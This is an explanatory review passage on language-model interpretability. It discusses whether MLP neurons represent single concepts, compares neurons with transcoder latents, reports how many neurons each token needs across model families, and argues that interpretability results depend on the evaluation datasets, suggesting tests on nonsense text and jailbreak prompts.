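These findings mostly concern strong activations, and weaker ones appear less disentangled. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily the texts that activate a unit can be told apart from other texts, for both neurons and the latents of transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP's computation. Neurons and latents scored about equally on their strongest activations, but neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma-2-2B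 whose gate weights separate into several concepts, including words for time, negation, and terms from programming graphical interfaces.

An ordinary linear readout uses a neuron's whole range of activation, so if weak activations mix several concepts, the readout may still need other predictors to cancel the unwanted ones. Setting weak activations to zero first would remove some of that mixing, but the readout would then miss inputs where the concept is only weakly present.

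### What a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to several kinds of text and still have one effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore studies what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so context can change the size and sign of the contribution but not the line it lies along.

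They interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The lens is a matrix. To compute it, as Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, one nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages this response over many positions and prompts. Multiplying the result by the model's output weights shows which tokens a given vector tends to promote.

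Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This finding is about what neurons output, so a neuron could still respond to several unrelated inputs.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

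Let p be 1 when the text calls for the name of the password cracker and 0 otherwise, and let q be the same for the Gospel author. Suppose, as a simplification, that the strength of the neuron's activation is p + q, and that p and q are never both 1. The verdict then depends on which concepts are on the list:

| Concepts on the list | Does the neuron mix them? | What a readout needs |
|---|---|---|
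| "The next word is John" | No | This neuron alone |
| Password cracker, Gospel author | Yes | Another unit to tell the two apart |

Steering has the same ambiguity. Increasing the neuron's activation to promote "John" is selective if the target is the word itself. But switching the neuron off to remove the model's knowledge of the password cracker could also weaken its answer about the Gospel.

The 1% figure depends on this choice too. A method that interprets a vector by the tokens it promotes tends to count two meanings as one if they share a word. The J-lens also averages over contexts, so it could miss effects that appear only in particular sentences.

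In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful without further training. They picked each neuron by what activates it and what it writes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, as one would expect from neurons with clear outputs. The weaker detection could mean that harmfulness is spread over many neurons, but the classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

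### Single-purpose neurons and scattered concepts

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but readable. Each fact is then spread across many neurons, with little mixing of unrelated concepts in each neuron.

Each neuron can represent a single clear concept even when a readout for one of the researcher's concepts needs several neurons. This is impossible in an invertible linear code with as many units as concepts, but neurons don't have to form such a code. A network may have many neurons for each concept on the researcher's list, and they may represent narrower concepts than the list does. In the circuit for Dallas, the neurons for "capital" include one specific to English, one that works in several languages and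 one for Washington, D.C. A readout that has to detect every mention of a capital may need several of them, just as a readout for "dog" needs all ten breed latents.

Some concepts may have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran sparse probes on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, and neurons matched or beat transcoder latents in all eight comparisons. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the neuron probes still had an average AUC of 0.988. But in the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, the transcoder latent fired on the target phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, and the neuron did so for almost none. Despite the high AUC, the neurons mainly responded to something else and happened to separate the phrase from the other examples, like the early-layer neurons that responded to "social security".

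The two kinds of evidence are compatible because an audit can find that nearly every neuron has a clear function without showing that every concept has a neuron. Mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons, may have neurons for more concepts. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the selected neurons fired on 20.1% of the target phrases.

When a concept already has its own neuron, a dictionary may simply relearn that neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents whose input and output directions both matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these latents made up a minority of the dictionary but often accounted for about half or more of all activations. In the models they examined in detail, such latents were much less common in early layers.

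The matching latents were also far more reproducible. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents for Gemma 3 4B, roughly 8,100 matched a neuron, and 94% of those reappeared when the researchers retrained it from a different random start. Only about 9% of the other latents did. This suggests that neurons are a stable part of what such dictionaries learn. The latents without a matching neuron can still be useful, since thousands of them were interpretable, including some for phrases.

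### Neurons per token and predictors per concept

The finding that 320 of 4,096 neurons are nearly enough came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Within every family of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the total grew faster than the share fell.

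| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also revised the original figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues had left one shared expert, which processes every token, untouched and had not counted its neurons. With those neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

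Part of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. An expert's neurons only receive the tokens the router sends them, which can make their strongest activations look more selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choices depend less on which token it receives.

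It would be a mistake to read 286,000 as the number of predictors a concept needs. It counts the neurons that support a whole prediction, across all layers and all the concepts involved. The counts can differ in either direction, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Neurons to keep on one token | Predictors for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 30 concepts affect the next word, and each has its own neuron | 30 | 1 for any of them |
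| Ten neurons each detect one dog breed, and the text mentions a poodle | 1 | 10 for "dog" |
| Two neurons carry identical copies of tense, and later layers add them | 2 | 1 for tense |

In the last case, a probe can use either copy, but the network's later weights are fixed, so removing one copy halves the signal they receive. A concept can also be spread over many neurons even when the count per token is low, because the ten breed neurons are active on different tokens.

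A larger model may need more neurons per token because it uses more knowledge to make each prediction. It also has to meet a stricter standard when the allowed rise in loss is a percentage. If the small model's loss is 3 and the large model's is 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.087 for the small model but only 0.058 for the large one. So the growing number of neurons doesn't show that neurons become more mixed as models grow, though it does make a complete explanation of any single prediction longer.

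### The texts behind the results

A neuron that looks single-purpose on ordinary text might respond to something else on text the researchers never tried. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the conclusions of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues depend on which documents they used. One reason to study a network's internals is to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, so explaining its behaviour on familiar text is a weak test. The post suggests trying nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, prompts whose patterns the model must learn on the spot, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation based on neurons should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

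The average loss can hide this kind of failure. If removing weak activations left the loss unchanged on 99% of tokens but nearly quadrupled it on the rest, the average would rise by about 2.9%, assuming all tokens started with the same loss.

Tigges and colleagues' synthetic texts partly answer the objection, because they show that a description can predict strong activations beyond the corpus. But those texts were written to match a meaning the researchers had already found, so they provide little evidence about meanings that nobody has noticed. A harder test would fix each neuron's description using ordinary text, then count how many of the neuron's strong activations on jailbreaks or nonsense the description fails to predict.
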